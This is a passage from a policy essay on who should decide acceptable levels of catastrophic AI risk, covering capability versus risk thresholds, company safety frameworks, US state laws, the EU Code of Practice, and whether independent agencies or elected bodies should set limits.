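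Maritime regulators borrowed more carefully from aviation, taking its ratio of risk to benefit instead of its risk limit and measuring benefits by company revenue. Applied to AI, this method would allow for AI being more useful than shipping. But Koessler and colleagues point out that revenue may miss many of AI's benefits, such as basic scientific discoveries. Schuett's respondents mildly favoured adapting other industries' limits, but agreed more strongly (0.82) that such limits might not apply to AI.

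A number can also come from a statute. In *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds*, Anterola, Ball and colleagues (2026) compared the expected yearly harm from AI-assisted cyberattacks with $1 billion, a figure from California's AI safety law. They estimated that a model able to carry out a complete attack on a company network would cause more harm than that if anyone could use it online. To stay below $1 billion, the developer would have to cut criminals' effective access to about 1.5% of what it would be without restrictions. These estimates depend on the researchers' own assumptions about how attackers would use the model. The legislature chose $1 billion to define a single catastrophic incident, not an acceptable amount of harm per year. For biological weapons, Anterola and colleagues found too little evidence to propose any number.

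Other proposals do not choose a figure. Raman, Madkour and colleagues (2025), in *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence*, recommend wide safety margins and deliberation among many groups, but do not say what probability of disaster is intolerable. *Bounding the Black Box* (2026) proposes a statistical test of whether an AI system stays below an acceptable failure rate. It says engineers cannot determine that rate, and calls for public deliberation. For uses such as emergency response, it finds neither a social consensus on the rate nor an accident record from which to derive it. Yet it models this deliberation on the process by which experts set aviation's one-in-a-billion standard, with little public involvement.

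### What experts can rule out

Experts may be useful even if they don't choose a risk limit. They can identify options that are bad under any plausible set of values, and a legislature could forbid those while people still disagree about the rest.

With growth of 10%, every version of Jones's second model in the table makes a risk below 1.9% acceptable and one above 57% unacceptable. The 75% chance of catastrophe in the AI Futures Project's full-speed scenario would therefore be unacceptable, if catastrophe there means extinction. But company heads' estimates of 10% to 25% lie between the two bounds. At a risk aversion of 2 or 3, people should refuse such a risk if AI will only make them richer, and accept it if AI will also halve the death rate. Even if experts agreed on a figure in that range, their agreement would not settle whether the risk is acceptable.

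The range between the bounds also depends on which values count as plausible. If AI brings infinite consumption and society gives more weight to the future, the highest acceptable risk runs from 0.9% to 99%. Jones finds it "unappealing" that log utility would justify any risk short of certain extinction for infinite consumption, and most people would probably agree. But his decision to set that conclusion aside is a value judgment rather than an economic finding.

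Experts can rule out more when waiting is an option. Suppose that using AI now carries a 5% risk of extinction, and that a year of safety research would halve it. With Jones's other numbers unchanged, societies with a risk aversion of 1, 2 or 3 would all do better to wait than to go ahead now, whether or not AI lengthens lives. They may still disagree about whether to use AI after the research. If AI brings only wealth, the society with a risk aversion of 3 would rather not use it at all than accept the remaining 2.5% risk.

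If a longer delay of ten years allowed research to cut the risk from 5% to 0.5%, a society with log utility should still go ahead now, because it would lose too much growth by waiting. The two more cautious societies should wait if AI brings only wealth, but they too should go ahead now if AI would also halve the death rate, because people who might otherwise have lived would die during the delay. Most people in Noetel's Australian survey favoured a delay of this kind.

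Even the case for waiting a year depends on experts roughly agreeing on the facts. LeCun would deny that the risk is 5%, and Yampolskiy would doubt that a year of research could halve it.

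## The value judgements inside AI thresholds

An AI regulator could try to avoid choosing an acceptable level of risk by setting a capability threshold, such as the ability to help someone with basic scientific training make a biological weapon. A developer whose model reached the threshold would have to add safeguards or stop. A risk threshold is instead a limit stated as a probability and severity of harm, such as a yearly chance of 1 in 10,000 of an attack that kills 1,000 people. Companies mostly rely on capability thresholds because they are easier to test. Somebody still has to decide how much help is too much, and that decision may implicitly set an acceptable level of risk, even though capability thresholds look like a matter for engineers.

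The charge against an independent agency that sets such a threshold has four premises:

1. An AI threshold implies a level of acceptable risk, because it lets through every model that falls below it.
2. How much catastrophic risk to accept is a contested question of values.
3. Whoever sets the threshold therefore answers that question for everybody.
4. The agency's officials are unelected, and no elected body has told them what level to use.

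An agency that sets an AI threshold before public preferences are settled decides a contested value without authority. This argument is mostly right, but it is a poor reason to go without public thresholds, because AI companies already make the same judgements with less authority than an agency would have.

### How a tolerated risk becomes a test score

Suppose ten people a year try to use AI to make a weapon that would kill thousands. A society that tolerates a 1 in 10,000 chance each year that one of them succeeds can allow each attempt a chance of about 1 in 100,000. It would therefore allow a model that gives each attempt a 1 in a million chance. A society that tolerates only a 1 in a million chance each year must limit each attempt to about 1 in 10 million, so it would bar the same model. The two societies agree about what the model can do and how many people will misuse it, but they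 differ in how much risk they tolerate.

Nobody can measure a one-in-a-million chance directly, so testers would probably break the attempt into steps. Suppose there are five hard steps, with independent outcomes and the same chance of success at each. An attacker with a 10% chance at each step has a 1 in 100,000 chance of completing all five, while one with a 4% chance at each step has about a 1 in 10 million chance. The tolerant society would therefore set its capability threshold at 10% per step and the strict one at 4%. An engineer could easily mistake that gap for a detail of test design, although it represents a hundredfold difference in danger.

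Facts also affect the result. If 1,000 people a year made the attempt instead of ten, the model's yearly risk would be about 1 in 1,000, and both societies would bar it. So a regulator needs good estimates as well as a risk tolerance, and two regulators with the same values may set different thresholds because they expect different numbers of attackers.

The example supports the first premise, with a qualification. A threshold always permits some risk, but the person who sets it may not know how much. Raman and colleagues observe that capability tests can implicitly encode a tolerance for risk. An official who picks 10% because it is a round number has never considered whether 1 in 10,000 is acceptable, yet other people will bear that risk.

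Some thresholds imply much less. The European Union's AI Act places extra duties on general-purpose models trained with more than 10²⁵ calculations. This threshold determines which models need closer attention, not which are safe enough to release. Setting it still involves a choice between errors. Orwat, Bareis and colleagues (2024) point out in *Normative Challenges of Risk Regulation of Artificial Intelligence* that a broad category burdens harmless systems while a narrow one misses dangerous ones. They were discussing the Act's category of high-risk uses, but a threshold for computing power has the same problem.

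The third premise also needs qualifying, because a regulator can sometimes set a threshold without choosing between the two societies' values. If every available model gave an attacker either one chance in a billion or one in a hundred, both societies would allow the first kind and ban the second, so any threshold between their two limits would suit them both. The regulator has to choose only when a model's risk falls between those limits. That will probably happen eventually, because developers keep improving their models.

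### Harms, severity, probability and baseline

A complete risk threshold has five parts: the harms it counts, how severe they must be, how probable they may be, what the regulator compares the model with, and how much proof the developer must supply. In *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management*, Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues (2026) describe such choices as part of planning, the stage before anyone measures a risk. People may agree about some parts and not others. Almost everyone would count an attack that killed a million people as a harm, but polls provide no evidence that the public agrees on what probability of one is tolerable.

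Developers don't all count the same harms. Google DeepMind's safety framework covers harmful manipulation as well as weapons and cyberattacks. The Canadian company Cohere leaves out nuclear risks and AI models that copy themselves because it considers research on them still immature. Raman and colleagues at first counted only malicious uses of advanced capabilities as intolerable risks. After consulting outsiders, they added slower harms such as large-scale discrimination and economic disruption. They argue that focusing on spectacular dangers can draw attention away from harms that AI already causes. Someone who wants a regulator to concentrate on the risk of extinction could reasonably object to the longer list.

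Companies also set different thresholds for severe harm. OpenAI counts harm as severe if it kills or gravely injures thousands of people or causes hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. For misuse, xAI's framework refers to more than 100 deaths or over $1 billion in damage. California's AI safety law, SB 53, sets the threshold at more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, from a single incident. An attack that killed 500 people would exceed the Californian and xAI figures but not OpenAI's.

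Putting deaths and dollars side by side also implies an exchange rate between them. The rate is $20 million per casualty in California and $10 million per death at xAI. For OpenAI it is about $100 million per casualty, if "thousands" means 2,000 and "hundreds of billions" means $200 billion. Probably nobody intended these rates, but a regulator that used the definitions to decide which model was more dangerous would be applying them.

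Most published thresholds omit the tolerated probability. In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) examined the frameworks of 12 companies and found that none stated its risk tolerance as a combination of severity and probability. OpenAI, for example, defines severe harm but doesn't say whether it would accept a 1% chance of it. Google DeepMind called its thresholds for misaligned models (those that pursue aims their developers did not intend) exploratory and declined to attach explicit criteria for acceptable risk to them.

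The baseline determines how much of a danger counts against a model. A developer may compare its model with a world without AI, with what an attacker could find on the internet, or with models that competitors have already released. Stelling and colleagues found that OpenAI and Anthropic both took competitors into account. Anthropic's 2025 policy said that if a rival released an equally dangerous model without equivalent safeguards, Anthropic might lower its own safeguards, because this would add little to the total risk.

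There is a fair argument for judging a model only by the risk it adds to existing models, since a company that holds back alone gives up the benefits of its model and may make nobody noticeably safer. But small additions accumulate. If each new model raises the risk by a tenth over the models before it, 20 releases will multiply the risk almost seven times, even though no single developer will have added much. California's legislature partly ruled out this approach. Its definition of catastrophic risk excludes information that is publicly available elsewhere, but only if the other source is not another general-purpose AI model.

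### How much proof is enough?

Evidence about a model is never complete, so somebody has to decide when to stop testing. In *The Scientist Qua Scientist Makes Value Judgments* (1953), the philosopher Richard Rudner argued that such decisions depend on values. Because evidence never makes a hypothesis certain, a scientist who accepts one has to judge that the evidence is strong enough, and how strong it needs to be depends on how bad a mistake would be. Rudner would demand far more evidence that a drug contained no poison than that a batch of belt buckles had no defects. Philosophers use the term "inductive risk" for the chance of accepting a false hypothesis or rejecting a true one.

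Suppose a dangerous AI model completes a step of the weapons task in 10% of trials and a safe one does so in 1%. The testers don't know which kind they have, and they fail any model that completes the step even once.

| Number of trials | Chance that a dangerous model passes | Chance that a safe model fails |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 12% | 18% |
| 50 | 0.5% | 39% |
| 100 | 0.003% | 63% |

Statistics can supply every figure in the table but can't show which row is best. Someone who mainly fears an attack will prefer 100 trials, and someone who mainly fears losing a useful model will prefer 20. A test with 200 trials that failed a model only after eight successes would ease the conflict, because both errors would be rarer than 1%. But that test takes longer and costs more, and real evaluations may need expert judges or laboratory work for every trial. For this reason, Orwat and colleagues count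 decisions about sample size and intensity of testing among the value judgements in AI regulation.

The burden of proof matters most when evidence is scarce. A dangerous model has a 35% chance of getting through ten trials without a success, so passing them proves little. After such a result, the model stays off the market if the developer must prove it is safe, but the developer can release it if the regulator must prove it is dangerous. In the Benzene case, the Supreme Court put the burden on the regulator to show that a risk was significant.

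Richard Jeffrey, another philosopher, replied to Rudner in 1956 that scientists can avoid these judgements by reporting only how probable a hypothesis is and leaving others to act on it. AI testers could similarly report that a model succeeded in three of 100 trials, so that its true success rate is probably between about 1% and 9%, and let ministers decide whether to permit the model. The testers would then avoid making a large value judgement, which is a good reason to publish results along with a pass or fail.

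It would not remove every such judgement, as Heather Douglas showed in *Inductive Risk and Values in Science* (2000). One of her examples is research on dioxin, an industrial pollutant. Three groups of pathologists examined liver samples from the same rats and reported different numbers of tumours. A pathologist who classes borderline samples as cancerous will more often exaggerate the danger, and one who classes them as healthy will more often understate it. AI testers make similar choices when they score a partly correct answer or decide how hard to push a model that refuses to help. These choices affect the figures before any minister sees them.

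Parliament need not vote on every judgement of this kind. Legislators could not review the grading of each answer, and most disagreements about grading probably change a result only slightly. But they could tell testers which way to lean in doubtful cases. Without that instruction, an agency must choose for itself how to weigh a missed danger against a needless ban.

### Who makes these choices now

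Governments have mostly left the acceptable level of risk to companies. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, 16 AI companies promised to define thresholds above which they would consider severe risks intolerable. According to Raman and colleagues, 27 countries and the European Union also said they would define thresholds before the next summit, in Paris. Both pledges mentioned input from trusted outsiders. The Paris summit ended without agreed thresholds.

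Companies have documented little effort to seek that input. Stelling and colleagues scored each of the 12 frameworks from 0% to 100% on 65 criteria drawn from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Almost every framework scored zero on whether the company sought outside guidance or public input when it set its risk tolerance. Google DeepMind scored 10%, for mentioning research and information shared through industry forums. No company documented a process for choosing its tolerance.

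The review covered only the frameworks, so a company may have consulted people without saying so there. Anthropic and OpenAI have both run experiments with public input, but those concerned how models should behave, not how much catastrophic risk to accept. The reviewers work for SaferAI, an organisation that promotes stricter risk management, and judged companies against standards that SaferAI helped develop, so their scores for quality are open to dispute, but the absence of a documented public consultation is much easier to check. Anthropic has replaced its policy since the review, so its score may be out of date.

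The European Union asks companies to explain their choice. Developers of the most capable models can show that they comply with the AI Act by signing its Code of Practice, published in 2025. Signatories must set criteria for deciding whether a model's risks are acceptable, justify them and include a safety margin. They may go ahead only if the risks meet the criteria. The Code names four kinds of risk that every signatory must consider: weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks, loss of control over AI, and harmful manipulation. It does not specify what probability of each would be tolerable.

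Signatories send their frameworks to the AI Office, which is part of the European Commission. Suppose a company argues that a yearly risk of 1 in 1,000 is acceptable and officials find this too high. To object, they need some idea of an acceptable level, and the European Parliament has not given them one. The back-door charge therefore applies to the AI Office if it reviews the criteria strictly, although the Commission answers to the Parliament and is less insulated than Tucker's agencies. If the Office accepts whatever criteria a company proposes, the company decides how much risk is acceptable.

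In California's SB 53, legislators decided which harms count and how severe they must be, but the largest developers choose and publish their own capability thresholds. The law covers "foreseeable and material" risks without saying how probable a risk must be to count as material. Stelling and colleagues note that a developer can be fined up to $1 million for violating its own framework, though they find it unclear what would count as a violation. Making fewer commitments in the framework also leaves a developer with fewer ways to incur a fine.

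New York came closer to setting a standard of acceptable risk. In June 2025 its legislature passed the RAISE Act, which would have banned the release of any model that posed an "unreasonable risk" of critical harm. The bill defined critical harm as 100 or more deaths or serious injuries, or at least $1 billion in damage. Courts would have had to decide which risks were unreasonable, so a developer could not have settled the question alone. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the bill that December after legislators agreed to amendments that removed the ban and brought the law close to California's.

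At the federal level, six companies signed an accord with President Trump on 29 September 2026. It is voluntary but "morally binding" and leaves room for later legislation, according to Free Press Journal's *US President Donald Trump, Tech Giants Sign 'Morally Binding' Frontier AI Safety* (2026). The accord provides for technical controls, internal monitoring, outside audits and oversight by company boards.

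In December the White House published deadlines for these commitments, as Stan (2026) reported in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*. By 31 December each company is to form a safety team, hire an external auditor and announce a timetable for its technical controls. By 31 January 2027 it is to have minimum internal standards for those controls and should aim to hold a board committee meeting to review compliance. The auditors have no deadline for finishing their work, and none of the commitments sets an acceptable level of risk.

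An auditor can check whether a company follows its own standard without asking whether the standard permits too much danger. The Hitavada's *Tech giants vow to safeguard 'super intelligence'* (2026) quoted Mark Zuckerberg, the head of Meta, as saying the accord should give people confidence that the technology "works in the way that we intend". That is a different test from whether the public would accept the risk. A model can work as its developer intends and still help a terrorist, if the developer thought the chance of that was small enough to accept. Zuckerberg also called the accord a start, so later standards may go further.

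Elected politicians are more directly involved in the accord than they would be in an independent agency's threshold. The president signed it, and the director of national intelligence, whom he can dismiss, chairs the task force that oversees it. But the task force agreed the deadlines with the companies, according to Political Wire's *Trump AI Task Force Sets First Safety Control Deadlines* (2026), and Congress has not voted on them. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summarised the terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves."

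| Arrangement | Who chooses the harms and their severity | Who chooses how much risk is acceptable | Who judges the evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Company frameworks | The company | The company, usually without a number | The company |
| EU Code of Practice | The Code names four kinds of risk | The company, which must justify its criteria | The company, with review by the AI Office |
| California's SB 53 | The legislature | The company | The company |
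| New York's RAISE Act, as amended | The legislature | The company | The company |
| White House accord | The company | The company | The company, with an auditor it hires |

### Leaving the level to technical standards

Legislators can also pass the choice to a technical standards body, sometimes without appearing to. In *Acceptable Risks in Europe's Proposed AI Act*, Fraser and Bello y Villarino (2023) examined the Commission's original proposal for high-risk AI systems, such as those employers use to select staff. It would have required developers to reduce risks "as far as possible" and judge whether the remaining risks were acceptable, taking account of the "state of the art" as reflected in technical standards.

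Read literally, "as far as possible" leaves no room to weigh safety against cost. But a developer can almost always add one more safeguard, so it has to stop somewhere. Fraser and Bello y Villarino argue that the standards would in practice set that stopping point. People from the technology industry dominate the bodies that write the standards, while civic groups often lack the money or standing to take part. The two scholars doubt that such bodies have the political legitimacy to decide how much risk society should bear. They quote the Commission's view that judging an acceptable level of risk is "an eminently political responsibility".

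European rules on medical devices illustrate the problem. From 2010 the Commission insisted that manufacturers reduce risks without regard to economic considerations. Firms that certify devices complained that they no longer knew where risk reduction could stop. Some consultants advised manufacturers to keep analysing costs, but in a separate document. The rule gave companies a reason to hide how they traded safety against cost, but didn't stop them from doing it.

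The phrase "state of the art" may also leave the value judgement to the companies. If it means good practice in the industry, smaller developers will copy the largest ones. Google had recently announced that it would "recalibrate" the level of AI risk it was willing to take to keep up with OpenAI. Google's earlier caution may have been excessive, as Fraser and Bello y Villarino allow, but commercial rivalry is a poor guide to how much risk is in the public interest.

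The final AI Act replaced "as far as possible" with "as far as technically feasible" but still requires the remaining risk to be judged acceptable. Orwat and colleagues, who studied the final text, found that standards bodies and companies would make many of the most important value judgements. They add that a standard may cover only procedures, such as keeping records and repeating tests. A company could then comply while choosing its own acceptable error rate. They argue that legislatures or courts should make the major choices, with the people affected taking part.

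Both papers are mainly about discrimination, privacy and other rights, and some of their arguments don't apply to catastrophes. For example, Orwat and colleagues object to quantifying violations of human dignity, but deaths are easy to count. They also contrast rights with fields such as workplace safety, where science can help set thresholds by measuring how much exposure causes harm. But when OSHA reissued its benzene limit in 1987, it had estimated the deaths at both the old and new limits and still had to decide how many were too many. A regulator with a reliable estimate of AI risk would still have to decide how much risk was too much.

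### What would count as authority?

Whether the fourth premise is true depends on what a legislature has to supply. Blinder would probably say that officials have authority if Congress creates the agency, gives it a goal and can take its power back. On that view, an agency told to keep AI risk "acceptable" could choose 1 in 10,000 or 1 in a million. Rehnquist's opinion in the Benzene case implies that it could not, because Congress would have avoided the hard choice. Tucker would want elected politicians to set or approve the level, with broad agreement behind them.

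Rehnquist and Tucker have the better argument when a vague word covers a large disagreement. A vote for "acceptable" risk is compatible with both tolerances in the weapons example, so it can't authorise one over the other. At most, it authorises the agency to choose. This may satisfy a court, but voters would struggle to know whom to blame for the result, and members of Congress who voted for the word could later say they had meant something stricter.

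A legislature can reduce the problem without designing every test. California's legislators have already defined the harms and their severity. They could also set a tolerated probability, specify the baseline, and say which error is worse. The agency would then estimate how many people would misuse a model and work out what test score kept the risk within the limit. If legislators were unwilling to choose a probability, they could require the agency to publish its assumptions and the yearly risk its threshold permits. The figure would be rough, but legislators could then object to the level of risk instead of arguing about whether 4% or 10% was the right score.

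### Having no threshold also sets a level of risk

Supporters of regulation have a strong reply to the back-door charge. If no public body sets a threshold, each company still decides when its model is safe enough to release, and people outside the company bear part of the risk. Stelling and colleagues point out that a company without an explicit risk tolerance still sets one through the safeguards it adopts, and that this implicit tolerance is harder for outsiders to scrutinise.

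Companies can also change a threshold when it becomes inconvenient. A draft of xAI's framework included specific capability thresholds. In July 2025 the company released Grok 4, which exceeded the draft's thresholds for cyberattacks. The final framework, published in August, left them out. xAI may have had good technical reasons to drop them, but it did not have to persuade a legislature, and voters had no way to reject the change.

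An AI company that risks a catastrophe endangers people who had no say in the risk and may live anywhere in the world, even if the company claims no public authority. It is like a driver who chooses to go at 80 on a road with no speed limit. Unlike a council that posts a limit, the driver is not telling anyone else how fast to drive, but he still endangers pedestrians who had no say in his speed.

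Elected politicians could regulate AI companies at any time, and voters could punish them for failing to. Their inaction therefore gives the present level of risk some democratic backing, but not much. A legislature may do nothing because its members disagree about the remedy, because companies lobby them, or because they have not studied the problem. Quinnipiac found that 86% of Americans favour independent safety standards, which makes it hard to read inaction as approval of whatever level of risk the companies choose.

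The companies don't openly defend a right to choose it alone either. Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI's head of global affairs, Chris Lehane, said in June 2026 that safety frameworks should continue to be developed "through democratic institutions". He was welcoming an order from President Trump, and his statement didn't commit OpenAI to anything specific.

The reply shows that no arrangement is neutral about acceptable risk, but not that an independent agency should choose the level. An agency's officials would have less financial interest in a lax threshold than a company does, and they would have to apply it to every developer. But a legislature can overrule a company by passing its first AI law, whereas to overrule an insulated agency it would have to change a law that earlier legislators had designed to resist political pressure. A threshold that was wrong by the public's own standards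 could therefore be harder to correct if an agency had set it than if a company had.

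## Whether delegation must wait for public agreement

The settled-preferences condition allows a legislature to regulate AI before the public agrees on an acceptable level of risk. The legislature can enact a limit by an ordinary vote and have a government department enforce it, because voters can later remove the politicians responsible. While the public is still divided about the limit, the condition rules out giving the job to officials who can keep the limit in place against the wishes of elected politicians. Public agreement may take many years to form, if it forms at all, so if the condition barred all regulation until then, that would be reason enough to reject it.

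### How much agreement is enough?

Few policies would qualify for delegation to an independent agency if a settled preference meant that everyone wanted the same numerical target. Even the 2% inflation target would not qualify, since some economists would prefer a higher one.

The philosopher Henry Richardson gives a deeper reason why requiring settled public preferences is too demanding. In *Democratic Autonomy* (2002), he argues that legislators cannot fix the ends of policy in advance and leave officials only the means, because people work out what they want partly by learning how they could get it. For example, a town may vote for a clean river and learn only from the cost estimates whether it meant clean enough for fish or for swimming. Agencies therefore always reason about ends, and Richardson wants them to do so openly, together with the people affected.

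The condition can allow for this because it requires preferences to be close, not identical, as in the inflation example. Richardson also regards arbitrary bureaucratic power as a threat to freedom. If officials will keep revising a goal while they pursue it, that is a reason to let elected politicians intervene, at least until the revisions become small.

### Does the condition protect the status quo?

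Requiring broad agreement usually helps whoever benefits from the present arrangement. AI companies now choose how much risk to accept, so a company that wanted to keep that power would have a reason to keep the public divided. Tobacco companies did something similar when they paid for research that cast doubt on the harm from smoking.

This would be a serious objection if Tucker's condition applied to all regulation. In the United States, a determined minority can block most laws, because ending debate in the Senate usually takes 60 of 100 votes. But a bill faces the same requirement whether it creates an insulated agency or gives the work to a department, and dropping Tucker's condition would not reduce the number of votes needed.

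Many people who want Congress to act now do not ask for regulators to be insulated from political control anyway. In September 2026 a coalition of campaign groups asked Senate leaders to empower "the government, not AI companies" to set binding safety standards, in a letter published by Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI, 2026). The coalition also wanted compulsory independent audits. Congress could meet both demands and still let the president dismiss the officials in charge. The same month, Adam Schiff, a Democratic senator from California, argued in *With AI Rapidly Evolving, Congress Cannot Afford to Sit on its Hands* (2026) that Congress had already failed once by leaving social media companies to regulate themselves. He was arguing for legislation, which is compatible with Tucker's principle.

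### Would a politically directed body hold firm?

A body under political direction can start work immediately, but it may not resist pressure. Suppose a minister has to decide whether to delay a model that a large company wants to launch before an election. If she delayed it, she would lose support now, while the danger would probably appear after she had left office, if at all. She would therefore be tempted to allow the launch, and insulating the body from political direction is meant to overcome that temptation.

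Recent American policy has been unsteady. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* describes a period when OpenAI advocated licensing for powerful models and governments held a summit on AI safety. The federal government later turned against regulation and opposed the states' attempts to regulate. In April 2026, Anthropic announced its Mythos model, which had unprecedented abilities in cyberattack and defence. Bullock (2026), in *Congress Should Do Something*, describes a remarkable shift among Trump administration officials, who had spent months dismissing concerns about AI and national security.

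Companies also try to influence the law. In October 2026 Politico published a draft federal bill that Anthropic had been circulating to lawmakers. In *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach*, Hashim (2026) wrote that the bill would arguably make it legally harder to stop the release of a dangerous model. After safety advocates objected, Anthropic said it would revise the bill (Stanciuc, 2026, *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*).

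The philosopher Philip Pettit thinks democrats should sometimes want to take decisions away from politicians. In "Depoliticizing Democracy" (2004), he describes three pressures that distort political decisions. Popular passion can push up prison sentences after a shocking crime. "Aspirational morality" leads people to support a law, such as a ban on prostitution, because it expresses an ideal, whatever its effects. Sectional interest can lead politicians to draw electoral boundaries that suit their own party. Pettit would have parliament keep ultimate control but appoint commissions at arm's length to handle such matters, guided by considerations that the whole public accepts as relevant.

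All three pressures could affect AI policy, but Pettit's solution works best when the shared considerations point to an answer. Everyone accepts that electoral districts should have roughly equal populations, so a commission can draw the map. Everyone also accepts that mass death is bad and curing disease is good, but those considerations do not determine how much risk of mass death to accept for a better chance of curing disease. A commission on AI risk would have to choose a weighting that the public does not share.

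Insulating an agency also doesn't protect it from political pressure on the legislators who write its mandate. If Congress had created an independent AI agency while the administration still dismissed the danger, the mandate would probably have been weak. The agency's independence would then have protected that weak mandate when officials changed their minds in 2026. A government that can change policy easily can give in to a company, but it can also respond to new evidence.

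While the public is divided, a body that follows the voters is doing its job. A legislature can make it harder for the body to follow a donor instead, without insulating the choice of limit from politics. It could require ministers to publish the test results and official advice before they decide, and to give written reasons if they reject the advice. It could also protect the testers from dismissal. After *Slaughter*, this protection may be the only form of independence an American AI body can still have.

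These measures would make a government's decision to accept too much risk visible, but they would not stop a determined government from making it. Visibility helps only if voters care enough to punish the government, and few American voters rank AI among their main concerns. This weakens the case for political control.

### When a mistake cannot be undone

A country that waits too long to make its central bank independent may suffer ten years of inflation, but it can learn from the experience. But if AI killed most of the population, there might be nobody left to reach an agreement. This is the hardest objection for Tucker's supporters to answer. A simple calculation shows how much depends on the quality of the alternatives.

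Suppose AI carries a 0.5% yearly risk of extinction without any public limit, and the public will take ten years to agree on one. Suppose also that a good independent agency would cut the yearly risk to 0.1%, while a department that sometimes gives in to pressure would cut it only to 0.25%.

| Who regulates during the ten years | Yearly risk | Risk over ten years |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 0.5% | 4.9% |
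| A department that sometimes gives in | 0.25% | 2.5% |
| A good independent agency | 0.1% | 1.0% |
| A lax independent agency | 0.4% | 3.9% |

The department achieves about three-fifths of the reduction that the good agency would, so the danger of waiting is mostly a reason to regulate now, by whatever means. But with 8 billion people alive, the remaining difference of 1.5 percentage points is an expected loss of about 120 million lives. Someone who was confident of getting the good agency could reasonably conclude that preventing that loss mattered more than democratic concerns.

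The case for insulating an agency from politics is open to doubt because the agency may be lax. A legislature that cannot agree on a limit may give the agency a vague mandate, and its first leaders may think the danger exaggerated. Over ten years, such an agency would leave people in more danger than a department under political control would, and a worried public would find it harder to correct. The risk of irreversible harm therefore favours insulation only if the agency is likely to be stricter than politicians would be. People who disagree about acceptable risk will also disagree about whether that strictness is desirable.

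Excessive caution also causes irreversible harm. A later government that relaxes a limit on AI cannot bring back people who died of a disease that AI would have cured. In Jones's models, even cautious societies sometimes did better by going ahead with AI than by accepting a long delay.

Temporary powers would reduce both dangers. A legislature could let a regulator halt a model for 90 days, after which elected politicians would have to extend or lift the halt. That would give politicians time to act before the damage was done and leave the lasting choice to them. A legislature could also insulate an agency for only five years, so that its supporters would have to win a second vote after people had experienced its decisions. In the United States, the president could probably still dismiss any official with the power to order a halt.

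### Can an agency create the agreement it needs?

Some critics think that public agreement follows delegation, rather than preceding it as Tucker argues. An agency regulating AI might win acceptance after it was set up, as West Germany's central bank did, if it showed people what they give up under a limit and what the limit prevents.

Richardson's theory supports part of this. He treats rulemaking as one stage in the process by which citizens decide what to do together, and he is sympathetic to negotiated rulemaking, in which an agency drafts a rule with the groups it will affect. Companies, patients and people worried about extinction might discover in such a negotiation that they could all accept a particular safeguard, or that they disagreed more than they had thought.

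The philosopher Cristina Lafont objects to arrangements that expect citizens to defer blindly to someone else's judgement. In *Democracy without Shortcuts* (2020), she argues that a society cannot get better policies by bypassing its citizens' beliefs, whether it hands decisions to experts or to a randomly chosen assembly. People can regard laws as their own only if they have a real chance to be persuaded of them, or to persuade others to change them. By this standard, an agency bypasses citizens when it sets a contested limit and hopes they will come to agree with it.

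Lafont objects to deference without control, so her objection does not rule out every kind of delegation. It also provides a good test for an agency that wants to build agreement. Publishing evidence, holding hearings and explaining trade-offs help citizens make up their minds, and an advisory body can do all three. The power to impose a limit adds only the experience of living under it. But people would gain the same experience from a limit set by a minister, and they could still vote to change it.

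An advisory body may also be easier to trust. Once an agency has chosen a limit, it has a reputation to defend, so it has a reason to present the evidence in ways that favour its choice.

### What people decide after deliberation

Deliberation among ordinary citizens might produce agreement faster than elections do. Deliberative polls survey the same people before and after they discuss an issue. Citizens' assemblies usually have fewer members, who meet for longer and write recommendations.

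In 2017, South Korea's government let a panel of 471 citizens consider whether to finish two partly built nuclear reactors, Shin-Kori 5 and 6. President Moon Jae-in had promised to cancel them. Over about a month, support for finishing the reactors rose from 37% to 57% and support for cancelling them rose from 28% to 39%, as most of the undecided made up their minds. When the organisers then allowed only two answers, almost 60% chose to finish the reactors, and the government accepted the result. A majority also wanted the country to rely less on nuclear power.

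The panel settled a practical dispute, but the underlying disagreement remained, since support for both sides grew. Its vote also concerned only two reactors, so a regulator could not have learned from it whether Koreans would accept a yearly meltdown risk of 1 in 10,000 or 1 in a million.

Exercises on AI have been further from setting a limit. In 2023 Meta and Stanford University's Deliberative Democracy Lab brought together 1,545 people from Brazil, Germany, Spain and the United States to discuss how chatbots should behave. In 2024 Belgium held a panel of 60 randomly selected citizens on the future of AI in the European Union. In 2025 the Stanford lab organised another forum in the United States and India, supported by several technology companies, on how AI agents should act for their users. These subjects are useful to companies that design products and to governments that want to know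 what worries people, but none of the three exercises produced a figure for the acceptable probability of catastrophe.

A more useful exercise would cover several levels of risk, include the option of a delay and report the full range of answers, not only the average. If 90% of participants still rejected a 1% risk after hearing the best case for accepting it, a legislature would have information that no existing poll provides.

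Lafont would not let such a panel make the decision. If its members became much more cautious after a weekend of discussion, a limit based on their new view would require everyone else to trust people they did not choose. She thinks assemblies are better used to start a public debate or show politicians where opinion might move. The Korean government gave its panel more authority than that, but elected politicians chose to accept the verdict and took responsibility for it.

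### Four ways to divide the work

A divided society has several intermediate options between leaving AI risk to companies and giving it to an independent agency. They differ mainly in who sets the acceptable level of risk and how easily that level can change.

| Arrangement | Who picks the level | What happens if opinion shifts |
|---|---|---|
| The legislature enacts a limit | Legislators | They must pass a new law |
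| A minister sets the limit and an agency applies it | The minister | The minister, or the next one, can change it quickly |
| An agency advises and politicians decide | Politicians, case by case or for a fixed period | The next decision can differ |
| An agency enforces an agreed outer limit | Legislators set the outer limit; politicians decide within it | Policy inside the limit changes easily, the limit itself slowly |

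Responsibility is clearest when the legislature itself enacts the limit, as Dutch legislators do for flood defences. But the law may stay in force after the knowledge behind it is out of date, as happened with America's ban on cancer-causing food additives. AI changes faster than chemistry did, so a legislature would do better to enact a tolerated level of risk than a particular test score.

Britain's inflation target, which the Chancellor sets, is an example of the second arrangement. For AI, a minister might announce the maximum yearly risk to be tolerated, and an agency would work out which models exceeded it. This is quick, which matters while both the technology and public opinion are changing, but it also gives companies one person to lobby.

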